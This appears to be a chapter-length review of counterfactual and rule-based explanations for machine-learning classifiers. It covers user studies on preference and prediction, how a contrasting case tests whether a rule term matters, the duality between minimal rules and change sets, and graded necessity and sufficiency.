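Readers can learn more by comparing the rows than by reading any one alone. Education and marital status each change in three of the four cases, which suggests that the model relies on both. Mothilal and colleagues attribute the reliance on marital status to a correlation in the data, where married people tend to earn more.

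They used a simple program in place of human readers, so they did not test whether people draw such conclusions. The program gave each new case the class of the nearest example it had seen. With ten or fewer contrasting cases, it imitated the model near the original case about as well as LIME, which fits a linear formula to 5,000 sampled cases. A person is unlikely to measure distances as consistently as the program does.

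The alternative is to show one well-chosen case. In *Ranking counterfactual explanations*, Lim, Prade and Richard (2025) rank the candidates by how generally they apply and how few features they change. For the first lender's applicant, this method would presumably rank having a guarantor above having low debt, because the lender approves everyone who has a guarantor. On 12 datasets, the method picked out a single best explanation in over 80% of cases. Lim and colleagues did not ask people whether they found the top-ranked explanations better.

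### Forms of display

There are several ways to show a person the same result. Suppose the second lender records the month of each application but doesn't use it in the score. All five explanations below are true of the refused applicant.

| Form | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Table | Income: £50,000 → **£62,500**. Debt: £30,000 (same). Month: January (same). |
| Sentence | If your income had been £62,500, the lender would have approved your application. |
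| Range | The lender would have approved any income from £62,500 to £70,000 with any debt from £25,000 to £30,000. |
| "Even if" case | Even if your income had been £62,000, the lender would have refused your application. |
| Alterfactual | If you had applied in July with the same income and debt, the lender would still have refused your application. |

A sentence is shorter than a table but leaves out the unchanged features. Showing them is useful because the counterfactual holds only while they stay the same. Some explanations also have to include what should not have happened. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) generate explanations for smart homes, where a lamp may be on because one automation rule has overridden another. In their template, the device would be in the expected state if certain changes had happened and certain others had not.

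From a range, the applicant learns that £65,000 would also have been enough. A single case doesn't establish this, because a classifier could approve at £62,500 and refuse at £65,000. A range is harder to compute because every combination of feature values inside it must get the other class.

An "even if" case changes the input towards the boundary without crossing it. It can show the applicant that even a substantial raise would not have changed the decision, and together with the counterfactual it shows that the boundary lies between £62,000 and £62,500.

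The alterfactual is the newest of these forms. *Alterfactual Explanations* (Mertes, Karle and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the case farthest from the original that gets the same class and lies at the same distance from the decision boundary. The change is deliberately large, so that readers can see that a feature doesn't matter when it goes from one end of its scale to the other with no effect. The paper's example is a credit model that someone wants to check for racial bias. A counterfactual about income doesn't show whether skin colour also played a part, whereas an alterfactual addresses that question directly. However, one alterfactual shows only that this change made no difference to the decision for this applicant.

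Mertes and colleagues say that only irrelevant features should change, but the formal definition also allows relevant features to change if their effects cancel out. For example, an applicant with an income of £62,500 and a debt of £40,000 has the same score as the original applicant, −0.5, and so is just as far from the boundary. A program that followed the formula alone could present this case as evidence that income and debt are irrelevant.

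### What people prefer

For years, researchers mostly chose among these options by intuition. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review in which only 21% of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations reported any test with users. Several recent experiments compare the usual measures of explanation quality with what people say they want.

In a pilot for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025), 20 online workers each read 20 scenarios about imagined credit refusals and chose the more acceptable of two ways to get the loan. They chose the nearer option 63.81% of the time and the one with fewer changes about 69% of the time.

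For the first figure, Choudhury and colleagues used only pairs in which plain distance favoured one option and a weighted distance favoured the other. They set the weights themselves, according to how hard they thought each feature was to change. Plain distance therefore scored 63.81% against one rival measure, on pairs where the two disagreed and guessing would have scored 50%. This is not an estimate of how often people would choose the nearest case from everything on offer.

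The participants' comments showed why the weights had failed. One participant would rather move from a private employer to a government one than borrow less, although the weights favoured borrowing less. Participants also disagreed with one another. One ranked changing their credit score among the easiest changes, and another ranked it last.

The main study therefore estimated weights for each person, reflecting how hard they considered each feature to change. Forty-one people completed two interviews of about an hour. In the first, each person made 25 choices between pairs of options, and their weights were estimated from these choices with a statistical model. In the second, they chose between the nearest option by plain distance and the nearest by their own weights, and picked the personally weighted one 80.2% of the time.

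To find participants' limits, the interviewers made a favoured option gradually more demanding, for example by raising the income it required in steps of $500, until the participant abandoned it. One participant ruled out any credit score above 780 because it would take years of on-time payments. Another could not see their income rising by more than 20% without a new job. People showed no preference for round figures, choosing ones such as $5,500 over exact ones such as $5,257.29 in 50.64% of pairs.

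Choudhury and colleagues combined the limits and the weights into a model of how people choose, which predicted 27 of 32 choices. Those 32 were the only scenarios in that part of the study where both options stayed within the person's limits, and they came from the same interviews that had inspired the model. The finding about personal weights is better supported, because the weights came from one interview and were tested in another. A lender could apply this finding by asking applicants what they can change before it computes an explanation. But all these choices concerned imaginary loans, and they don't show whether the participants understood the classifier.

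Preference also depends on the situation. Trapp and colleagues showed 17 people explanations of puzzling events in a smart home. Participants favoured a plain causal explanation when they were short of time, and a counterfactual when they wanted to fix the problem. The sample is small, but the result fits what each kind of explanation is for, since only the counterfactual shows what to do.

### What makes an explanation satisfying

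In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) started with 206 people's ratings of 30 counterfactual explanations and excluded ten people who failed quality checks. In one scenario, a 31-year-old woman who works 20 hours a week learns that she would earn more than the average if she had a bachelor's degree. Participants rated each explanation for overall satisfaction and for seven qualities: feasibility, consistency, completeness, trust, understandability, fairness and complexity.

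Feasibility and trust predicted satisfaction best. Trust meant believing that the suggested change would bring about the result. With the other ratings held constant, each extra point on either was associated with about 0.36 points more satisfaction on a six-point scale. Completeness came next, at 0.17 points. The seven ratings together explained 76% of the variation in satisfaction, and the five other than feasibility and trust still explained 58%.

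These figures don't show that making an explanation more feasible would satisfy people more. The same person gave all eight ratings of an explanation, and the ratings for five of the qualities rose and fell together. Someone who liked an explanation may have rated it higher on everything.

Domnich and colleagues also report that complexity was largely independent of the other ratings, and infer that extra detail need not reduce satisfaction. Their complexity scale ran from −2 (too simple) to +2 (too complex), with 0 as the ideal. Satisfied participants clustered near 0, and dissatisfied ones were more common at both ends. A test for a straight-line relationship will miss this pattern because the two ends cancel out, so complexity may well matter more than the analysis suggests.

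If people value feasibility and completeness, a program needs a way to measure them. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven standard automatic measures could stand in for human judgement. The measures included the number of changed features, the distance from the original case, the distance from recorded cases, and how closely the changed features matched those that mattered most to the model. The team generated 85 explanations for models that judged whether mushrooms were edible, how obese people were, and whether patients had heart disease. Each explanation appeared as a table with the changes highlighted and a short description. Each of the 167 participants rated 12 explanations for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction.

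Across all 85 explanations, six of the seven measures had almost no correlation with the combined rating (below 0.1 in size). The seventh, which scores how much closer the contrasting case lies to recorded cases of its new class than to those of any other class, had a correlation of 0.31. Combining measures hardly helped. The best combination for predicting satisfaction with the heart disease explanations used three measures and accounted for a third of the variation, and adding more made the predictions worse. With only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships. Weaker ones may exist, but they would be of little use to a designer who wants to skip the user study.

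The results for individual datasets conflict. For mushrooms, explanations with more and larger changes got lower numbers for detail and satisfaction, with correlations between −0.38 and −0.64. For obesity, several measures correlated positively with the ratings. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted fewer changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. However, their rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so a low number was a good rating. If they analyzed the ratings as participants gave them, the mushroom result means that people were happier with more changes. In either case, most of the measures are only weakly related to the ratings overall.

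### Whether people can predict the classifier

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict what it will do with a new case. This is a stricter test than asking people for ratings, and counterfactual explanations have had mixed success in helping people pass it.

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the recent experiments, which had three parts and 236 participants. It used an AI that estimated Dutch house prices from ten features. Because the AI output a price instead of a class, the explanations named changes that would have lowered the estimate by €50,000. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no explanation, a score for each feature's importance, a single contrasting case or a range of values. Within each group, participants saw either sentences, a table or a graphic.

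1. Participants saw a house, the AI's price and the explanation, and estimated the true price. They did this 20 times.
2. They saw 20 more houses without the AI's price or an explanation, and estimated both the true price and the price the AI would give.
3. For 30 further houses, they decided whether to let the AI estimate the price or to do it themselves.

In the first part, people who saw ranges made significantly better estimates than those who saw no explanation. In the second, which tested whether people could predict the AI, no group did better than any other. In the third, people who saw ranges handed the decision to the AI more often than those who saw no explanation, but this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

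Röber and colleagues overstate their evidence when they conclude that ranges are clearly superior, because no type of explanation differed significantly from another. Ranges did significantly better than no explanation, while single cases narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.079), but this does not establish that ranges are better than single cases. The gain in the first part may not reflect understanding either. The AI's price was on the screen, and participants generally made larger errors on their own than the AI did. Anyone whom the explanation persuaded to stay closer to the AI's price would have scored better without learning how the AI worked.

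Earlier experiments used simpler tasks. Warren and colleagues asked 127 people to predict whether an app would place a drinker over or under the legal limit for driving. The app used five features: units of alcohol, weight, drinking time, sex, and whether the person had eaten. Participants first judged 40 cases. After each one, they saw the app's answer, followed by a counterfactual (for example, that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4), a causal explanation ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units") or a bare statement of the result. They then judged 40 new cases without feedback. The percentages below cover both sets of cases.

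| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal explanation | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| No explanation | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Counterfactual explanations improved people's predictions significantly compared with no explanation, but by less than two correct answers out of 40. They did not improve predictions significantly more than causal explanations did, although people found counterfactuals far more satisfying and trusted them more. The group given no explanation scored between the other two on satisfaction and trust, and did not differ significantly from either.

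The type of feature made more difference than the type of explanation. People predicted better when the question concerned sex or a full stomach than when it concerned weight or drinking time, and they improved from the first round to the second only on those yes-or-no features. Accuracy tended to be lower for features with more possible values. This suggests that describing a credit score as "good" or "bad" instead of giving a figure may help, although the experiment did not test that.

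The counterfactual group may also have had an advantage unrelated to the form of the explanation. From the counterfactual about John, participants also learned the app's answer for a second drinker, identical except for one unit. Over 40 cases, they learned the answers for 80 drinkers, while the other participants learned the answers for 40. Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, largely removed this difference by using counterfactuals that gave no figures for the numerical features, such as that Zoe would have been over the limit "if she had drunk more units of alcohol". In their first experiment, 177 people rated 16 explanations and then predicted the app's answers for 16 new cases. They rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations but predicted equally well with both.

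Half the participants saw the same cases presented as a chemical safety problem, with sex and stomach fullness renamed as technical ratings. They predicted 56% of the answers correctly, while those who saw the alcohol version predicted 66%. The gap shows how much people rely on what they already know. In two later experiments, Celar and Byrne reversed every answer the app gave, and people did worse with alcohol than with chemicals because their own knowledge now misled them. Good predictions in a familiar field are therefore weak evidence that people have learned from an explanation.

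Counterfactuals did better when people had to decide for themselves. In Celar and Byrne's second experiment, 173 people imagined that the new cases described them and decided whether they would drive, or handle the chemical. Those who had read counterfactuals agreed with the app more often than those who had read causal explanations. But counterfactuals led to better decisions when driving was safe, while causal explanations led to better ones when it was not. Celar and Byrne suggest this is because mentioning the bad outcome helps. The bad outcome appears in the counterfactual when the person is safe to drive ("she would have been over the limit if…") and in the causal explanation when she isn't ("she was over the limit because…").

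A learning game showed a similar gap between performance and stated knowledge. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022) introduced the game, in which players at an imaginary zoo must discover through repeated choices which plants matter. Players who received counterfactual explanations did better than those who received none. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) then used the game to compare the closest contrasting cases with cases chosen to be more typical of the data. Players who saw the closest cases performed better, but they were no better at saying which plants were relevant. Both groups found the explanations easy to understand, with agreement close to 90%, so their own reports did not reflect the difference in performance.

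Mertes and colleagues found the reverse with alterfactuals, which improved people's knowledge of which features were relevant but not their predictions. They told 113 people about an imaginary AI that detected forged historical documents. It called a document forged if it had 50 words or fewer, or if it had 51 to 150 words and the parchment was light or medium in colour. The year of creation never mattered. People who saw only alterfactuals were better at saying which features were relevant than people who saw only counterfactuals, both kinds of explanation, or neither. Most of the advantage concerned parchment colour, which matters only for documents of 51 to 150 words. When participants predicted the AI's verdict on eight documents, the groups did not differ significantly.

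The groups in this experiment were not fully random. The researchers moved anyone who never opened an explanation into the group without explanations, and the reported statistics imply that only 45 people remained in the other three groups. Those 45 may have been more attentive than the rest, so any difference from the group without explanations may not be due to the explanations. Groups of about 15 are also too small to rule out a moderate effect on prediction. The poor results for people shown both forms together may be due to overload, as Mertes and colleagues suggest, or to the small groups.

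Differences between the tasks explain some of these conflicts. Counterfactuals helped prediction where the answer was yes or no, the features were few and familiar, and the explanation gave an exact contrasting value. They did not help people predict a house price from ten features. An explanation of what would lower a price by €50,000 describes how the price changes, but a person still has to work out the starting price. The success of the closest cases in the zoo game fits this account, because a case just across the boundary shows where the boundary is. So does the credit study, where people often preferred something other than the nearest case. They were choosing what to do, and for that purpose the effort of crossing the boundary matters more than its position.

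In most of these experiments, people felt better informed than they were, and differences between the tasks do not explain this. Warren and colleagues describe a higher-stakes experiment in which people used an app that recommended insulin doses. Participants who saw contrasting rules were better at identifying the decisive feature and felt they understood the app better. But they predicted its advice no better than people without explanations, and they tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

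### Mistaking the classifier for the world

People can also understand a counterfactual about a classifier correctly but draw a false conclusion about the world from it. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 people to advise Tom, a friend who wanted a higher salary. One group considered nine factors, including an advanced degree, an office plant, expensive haircuts and a penthouse flat. A second group also learned that an AI used these factors and had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. The third group also saw a counterfactual for every factor, such as "If Tom had owned an office plant, the AI system would have predicted" a salary of at least £30,000.

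For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they expected people with that feature to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it to raise his salary. The first question is about prediction and the second is about cause. For example, living in a penthouse is a reasonable sign of a high salary, but moving into one is unlikely to raise someone's salary.

Counterfactuals raised the recommendations significantly compared with both other groups, but they raised expectations no higher than the AI's prediction alone did. The explanations had therefore made people readier to treat plants or penthouses as causes of a high salary, without convincing them that these were better signs of one. The effect was small overall and absent for education and the choice between the public and private sectors, which people already regarded as causes of higher pay.

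Tešić and Hahn repeated the experiment with 271 people and told half of them, in a note, that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor linked to higher salaries need not cause them, and that the explanations described only the correlations. The counterfactuals again raised the recommendations of people who didn't get the note, but the recommendations of those who did were about the same as in the group that had seen only a prediction. The note did not significantly change how well people expected the factors to predict salary, so it corrected the causal mistake without making them dismiss what the AI had found.

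## How a contrasting case tests one term of a rule

A rule explanation can be true and still contain a term that makes no difference. The rule "if income is steady, debt is high and there is no guarantor, then refuse" has no exceptions, but the first lender refuses everyone with high debt and no guarantor, whether or not their income is steady. An applicant can't see this from the rule, and might conclude that a steady income counted against them. Contrasting cases can show which terms the decision depends on, if we search for them one term at a time.

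### The test, step by step

1. Pick one term of the rule and keep all the others true.
2. Break the chosen term by giving its feature a value that makes the term false.
3. Let the features that the rule does not mention take any values.
4. Look among these cases for one that the classifier puts in another class.

Any case found in step 4 is a witness for the term. It proves that the term matters, because without the term the rule would cover the witness and predict the wrong class for it. If there is no witness and the rule is sufficient, the term is redundant, because every case the rule would cover without it already gets the stated class.

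The lender's three-term rule mentions every feature, so step 3 has nothing to vary and each term has only one case to look up.

| Term to break | Resulting case | Decision | Verdict on the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income is steady | (0,0,0) | refuse | redundant |
| Debt is high | (1,1,0) | approve | matters |
| There is no guarantor | (1,0,1) | approve | matters |

Without the redundant term, the rule is "if debt is high and there is no guarantor, then refuse". Income is outside this rule, so step 3 applies. Two cases make the debt term false while keeping the guarantor term true. The lender refuses (0,1,0) and approves (1,1,0), which differ only in income. Someone who tried only the first would wrongly conclude that debt makes no difference.

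The income term is redundant only in this rule. The lender refuses (0,1,0) because the income is unsteady and there is no guarantor, and in that rule the income term has a witness.

A counterexample satisfies every term of a rule but gets another class, which shows that the rule is not sufficient. A witness is consistent with the rule and shows why one of its terms is needed. A witness for a term is always a counterexample to the rule without that term. For example, the approved applicant (1,1,0) is a counterexample to "if there is no guarantor, then refuse". Once the rule also requires high debt, it no longer covers that applicant, who becomes a witness for the added term.

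A search may find no witness because no case can break the term and satisfy the rest of the rule. For example, if a rule requires debt over £30,000, the further term "debt is over £20,000" can't be false while the rest of the rule holds. Such cases may also exist but all get the class the rule predicts, as with steady income. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) gives a separate formal check for each of these situations, for classifiers that are sets of rules. The checks can also use background knowledge that excludes some combinations of features, so the result for a term may depend on which cases count as possible.

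### When a failed search counts

One contrasting case is enough to show that a term matters, however it was found. A failed search shows that the term doesn't matter only if it covered every case that breaks the term and satisfies the others. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (Geng, Schleich and Suciu, 2022) compares the work of checking a rule with that of finding a contrasting case. If each of n features can take N values and a rule fixes k of the features, then N^(n−k) cases satisfy the rule, and checking it by trial means testing them all. One of the paper's datasets has 34 features, and a typical explanation uses about 10, which leaves N^24 cases. That is almost 17 million with two values per feature, and a trillion trillion with ten. A search for a contrasting case can stop at its first success, so trying a few values of each feature is often enough.

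Checking a rule against recorded cases is quicker, but it can miss exceptions. Geng and colleagues point out that a lender's files may contain very few people with ten open accounts, so the rule "if there are ten open accounts, then refuse" could fit every record and still be false.

A solver can search all the possible cases without listing them. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes a procedure that removes one feature from the rule, then uses a solver to look for a case that satisfies the rest of the rule but gets a different class. If the solver proves that no such case exists, the feature stays out. Otherwise it goes back in. The proof applies only to the class, so a redundant term can still affect the classifier's confidence, which may matter to someone who sees the score as well as the decision.

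To check whether a sufficient rule is minimal, it is enough to remove each term separately, as Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) explain in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*. Adding terms to a sufficient rule leaves it sufficient, because the longer rule covers only some of the same cases. So if any shorter version of a rule were sufficient, some version with a single term missing would be sufficient too. A rule with twenty terms therefore needs only twenty checks, even though it has over a million shorter versions. If the rule is sufficient and every term has a witness, meaning a case that meets the other nineteen terms but is classified differently, the rule is minimal.

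### Two terms that can each go, but not together

Suppose another lender refuses anyone who has either high debt or a recent bankruptcy, and an applicant has both. The rule "if debt is high and there was a bankruptcy, then refuse" is sufficient. Breaking only the debt term produces no witness, because the lender still refuses for the bankruptcy, and breaking only the bankruptcy term produces none because of the debt. Each term is therefore redundant while the other remains, but dropping both would leave the rule that the lender refuses everyone, which is false.

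The remedy is to drop one term and then test what remains. With debt out of the rule, step 3 lets debt vary, and an applicant with low debt and no bankruptcy is a witness for the bankruptcy term. The order of testing determines whether the resulting rule is "if there was a bankruptcy, then refuse" or "if debt is high, then refuse". Both rules are minimal and true, but an applicant who hears only the second may pay off the debt and be refused again because of the bankruptcy.

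### A term that matters although changing its feature does nothing

In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) use a small decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip an item. It predicts "read" if the item is short and either belongs to a new thread or has an author the user knows. Take an item that is short, in a new thread and by a known author. Moving it to an old thread does not change the prediction, because the author is still known. The thread is still relevant to the rule, because the same move would change the prediction to "skip" if the author were unknown.

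The rule "if the item is short and the thread is new, then read" depends on the term about the thread. A short item in an old thread by an unknown author shows this, because the tree predicts "skip" for it. The test can vary the author as well as the thread because the rule doesn't mention the author. The paper calls "short and in a new thread" the only minimal rule for a short item in a new thread by a known author, but by its own tree, "short and by a known author" is another.

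*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Tan and colleagues, 2020) discusses a classifier that gives a positive answer if 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5, where each feature is 0 or 1. The answer is positive exactly when x₁ is 1 and at least one of x₂ and x₃ is also 1. If all three are 1, changing only x₂ to 0 lowers the sum from 0.6 to 0.5, and the answer stays positive.

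If a classifier takes a majority vote of three features and all three votes are in favour, changing any one vote doesn't alter the result. Yet any two of the votes form a minimal rule, and both terms of that rule matter.

Changing one feature of the original case keeps every other feature at its original value, whereas testing one term of a rule only requires the rule's other terms to stay true. If changing a feature alone alters the class, the changed case shows that every sufficient rule true of the original case needs its term for that feature. If the class stays the same, some of those rules may still need their term for it.

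For a given case, Huang and colleagues call a feature necessary if it appears in every minimal rule, relevant if it appears in at least one, and irrelevant if it appears in none. They prove that a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can change the class. The item's length is necessary, while the thread and the author are relevant but not necessary. Checking necessity takes one search, with every other feature fixed. Relevance can be much harder to check, because a program has to find a minimal rule that includes the feature. For monotonic classifiers, checking necessity is tractable, but checking relevance is NP-hard.

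Philosophers and lawyers developed a similar test to decide what caused an event. Under the NESS test (for "necessary element of a sufficient set"), A caused B if A belongs to a set of actual events that was sufficient for B, and the set without A was not. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) credits the idea to Hart and Honoré and its detailed development to Wright, but mainly objects that the test never defines what makes a set of events sufficient. Sufficiency can be defined for a classifier, where a set of feature values is sufficient if every input that contains them gets the class. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) adds that an event still passes the test if a different sufficient set would have produced the same result without it. The new thread passes in the same way, even though the known author would have taken its place.

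### Minimal rules and minimal change sets

The two experiments correspond to two formal definitions. Let v be the original case, κ (kappa) the classifier and c the class it gives v. A set X of features gives a sufficient rule if

for every case x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c.

A set Y of features is a change set if

there is a case x such that xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c.

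The first definition covers every case that leaves the features in X unchanged, while the second requires only one case that leaves all features outside Y unchanged. Either set is minimal if removing any feature from it would make it fail its definition, though a different set with fewer features may also meet that definition.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved that minimal sufficient rules and minimal change sets determine each other. Every minimal sufficient rule contains at least one feature from every minimal change set, and removing any feature from the rule would leave it with none from at least one of those sets. The same holds with the roles reversed. Logicians call this minimal hitting set duality, and the proof builds on Raymond Reiter's work from the 1980s.

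| Classifier and case | Minimal sufficient rules | Minimal change sets |
|---|---|---|
| First lender refuses (1,0,0) | {debt, guarantor} | {debt}, {guarantor} |
| First lender approves (1,1,1) | {guarantor}, {income, debt} | {income, guarantor}, {debt, guarantor} |
| Refusal for debt or bankruptcy, both present | {debt}, {bankruptcy} | {debt, bankruptcy} |
| Short item, new thread, known author | {length, thread}, {length, author} | {length}, {thread, author} |
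| Majority of three votes, all in favour | any two votes | any two votes |

For the refused applicant, changing only the debt or only the guarantor is enough for approval, so any sufficient rule for the refusal must include both. For the approved applicant in the second row, every change set contains the guarantor, so a rule with only the guarantor is sufficient. The rule {income, debt} is also sufficient, because it shares a feature with each change set.

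A sufficient rule must mention at least one feature from every change set. Otherwise, changing the features in a set it missed would alter the class while leaving every term of the rule true, so the rule would have a counterexample. Conversely, a rule that shares a feature with every minimal change set is sufficient. If it were not, it would have a counterexample, and the features on which the counterexample differs from the original case would contain a minimal change set. The rule could not mention any of those features, because its terms are true of both cases, so it would share no feature with that change set.

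This gives a quick check on any rule offered as sufficient. If a contrasting case changes only features that the rule doesn't mention, the rule is false. The duality also shows which features can be ignored. According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a feature appears in some minimal rule exactly when it appears in some minimal change set. For the refused applicant, steady income appears in no minimal rule and no minimal change set.

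The formal terms fix each feature at its exact original value, but most rules that people read use ranges. Geng and colleagues proved a version of the duality for terms such as "income is at most 500". In their version, a contrasting case must break at least one term of every sufficient rule. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) finds that the duality still holds when each term is widened to include as many values as possible.

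Step 2 of the test needs care when a term covers a range of values. The second lender refused an applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 30 (in thousands of pounds), and the rule "if income is at most 50 and debt is at least 30, then refuse" is sufficient. A debt of 29 breaks the second term, but the lender still refuses, and the search finds no witness until the debt is down to 20. That witness proves that the rule needs some limit on debt, but not that the limit has to be 30. "Debt is over 20" would work equally well and cover more applicants.

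### Counterfactuals that hold for a whole region

A minimal change set guarantees only that one contrasting case exists. For the refused applicant, the set {debt} is correct because the lender approves (1,1,0), but it doesn't show which other features have to stay the same. In their 2026 paper, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva use solvers to certify explanations that also specify those features and guarantee the new class whatever values the remaining features take. They call these explanations conjunctive counterfactuals.

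The method applies the test of terms to the contrasting case instead of the original.

1. Find a minimal change set and a contrasting case that changes only those features.
2. Find a minimal sufficient rule for the contrasting case's new class that includes all the changed features. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that there always is one.
3. Hold the unchanged features that appear in this rule. Leave the rest free.

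For the contrasting case (1,1,0), the minimal rule is "if income is steady and debt is low, then approve". Debt is the feature that changes, so the applicant needs to keep a steady income. For (1,0,1), the minimal rule is "if there is a guarantor, then approve", so the applicant can add a guarantor without having to keep any other feature the same. A steady income therefore made no difference to the refusal but is necessary for one of the two ways to reverse it.

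Ignatiev and colleagues tried the method on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, using tree ensembles and small neural networks. It finished on every one.

| | Tree ensembles | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Features to change, mean (median) | 2.0 (1) | 2.1 (1) |
| Features to hold, mean (median) | 8.2 (7) | 20.6 (17) |
| Share of features left free | 58.3% | 17.4% |
| Explanations that cover only one case | 0.2% | 21.8% |
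| Seconds per explanation, mean (median) | 2.1 (0.5) | 0.3 (0.08) |

The guarantee is much more useful for the tree ensembles. The datasets had 27 features on average, so someone who must hold about 20 of them fixed learns little more than they would from a single contrasting case. Choosing a contrasting case farther from the boundary raised the share of features left free for neural networks to 22.2% and reduced the share of explanations that cover only one case to 11.8%.

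Lewis's account of counterfactuals would require listing every nearest contrasting case, which was far slower. On the tree ensembles, 428 of the 3,755 searches reached a five-minute limit. Of those that finished, half found at least 19 nearest cases, and one found 17,697.

The new explanations changed the same number of features as DiCE's or fewer in 87% of cases for tree ensembles and 80% for neural networks. The figures were 95% and 97% against Growing Spheres, which searches outwards from the original case, and almost 100% against a version of Wachter's method. The last result is partly because Wachter's method minimises the total size of the changes, not their number.

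Ignatiev and colleagues also found unnecessary changes in the contrasting cases that other methods return. They computed a minimal rule for the new class of each case. For tree ensembles, the rule left out at least one changed feature in 22.6% of DiCE's cases and 99.2% of those from Wachter's method. The person could have left such a feature as it was and still got the new class. The version of Wachter's method they tested aimed for a probability of 1, far past the decision boundary, which may have added unnecessary changes. The same test that detects redundant terms in a rule can therefore detect redundant changes in a counterfactual explanation.

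### Necessary and sufficient reasons

A counterfactual explanation can remove a value that the applicant has ("if your debt had not been high") or add one that the applicant lacks ("if you had had a guarantor"). Amgoud and Cooper call the first form a necessary reason and the second a sufficient reason, though other papers use "sufficient reason" for a minimal sufficient rule. Amgoud and Cooper derive this distinction from nine axioms, properties that a program for producing counterfactuals might satisfy. Feasibility requires an explanation to contain only values from the original case, Novelty requires it to contain only new values, and Success requires at least one explanation for every case. No program can satisfy all three without giving empty explanations.

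Amgoud and Cooper work out every compatible combination of the axioms and arrive at five types of explanation. The table lists only the shortest reasons of each type for the refused applicant (1,0,0).

| Type | What it guarantees | Reasons for the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | nobody without this is refused | no guarantor |
| Local necessary | this applicant, without this and with all else equal, is approved | high debt; no guarantor |
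| Global sufficient | everyone with this is approved | a guarantor; steady income with low debt |
| Sceptical sufficient | the same, using only values new to this applicant | a guarantor |
| Credulous sufficient | this applicant, with this and all else equal, is approved | low debt; a guarantor |

Nearly all existing programs give credulous sufficient reasons, the type with the weakest guarantee. The impossibility results help explain why. A program that must answer every query can't always give a necessary reason, and it can't always find new values that would change the class for everyone.

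Amgoud and Cooper illustrate the first limit with a classifier that suggests an outing based on the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day, with a friend who likes reading, it suggests the cinema. If the day were hot, it would suggest the beach, but if the day were mild, it would still suggest the cinema. If the friend liked skiing, it would suggest the mountains, but if the friend liked climbing, it would still suggest the cinema. Changing the temperature, the activity or both does not always change the outing, so the case has no necessary reason.

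The test of whether a term matters is less strict than the test for a necessary reason, because one new value that changes the class is enough for a witness. In the rule "if it is freezing and the friend likes reading, then cinema", the hot day is a witness for the temperature term and the skier is a witness for the activity term. Both terms matter, although neither is a necessary reason. The two tests give the same result for yes-or-no features, which have only one new value to try.

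Amgoud and Cooper object that a minimal change set is of no use to a person when a feature has several possible values, because it doesn't specify which new value works. Conjunctive counterfactuals avoid this problem by stating the new values. Amgoud and Cooper also argue that necessary reasons, where they exist, suit people better, because one short statement covers every replacement value. They base this on earlier findings that people like concise explanations, and do not compare the five types in a study with users.

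### Rules that hold only mostly

Strict sufficiency is often too demanding, since a single exception among millions of cases can defeat a rule. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) defines a looser standard. A set of features is sufficient to degree δ (delta) if, when those features keep their original values and the others vary at random, the predicted class stays the same with probability at least δ. Setting δ to 1 gives the strict definition.

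Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2022), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, grade both properties. For a condition C and a class y,

sufficiency = P(class is y, given C)

necessity = P(C, given class is y)

The sufficiency of a set of conditions C is the precision of the rule "if C, then y". Their necessity is the share of all cases in class y that the rule covers, so it is high when there are few other ways to reach the same decision. If the first lender's eight cases are equally common, shortening the rule for refusal raises one of these measures and lowers the other.

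| Rule for refusal | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income, high debt, no guarantor | 100% | 33% |
| High debt, no guarantor | 100% | 67% |
| No guarantor | 75% | 100% |

These measures describe a whole rule. To grade a single term, one can drop it and see how far precision falls. Let p be the rule's precision, s the share of the shortened rule's cases that dropping the term lets in, and q the share of those new cases that get the stated class. Precision then falls by

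s × (p − q)

For a sufficient rule, p is 1 and 1 − q is the share of witnesses among the new cases. Dropping "income is steady" from the three-term rule does not lower precision. Dropping "debt is high" from the two-term rule adds two new cases, one of them a witness, and lowers precision by 25 points. Dropping "there is no guarantor" instead adds two new cases, both witnesses, and lowers precision by 50 points.

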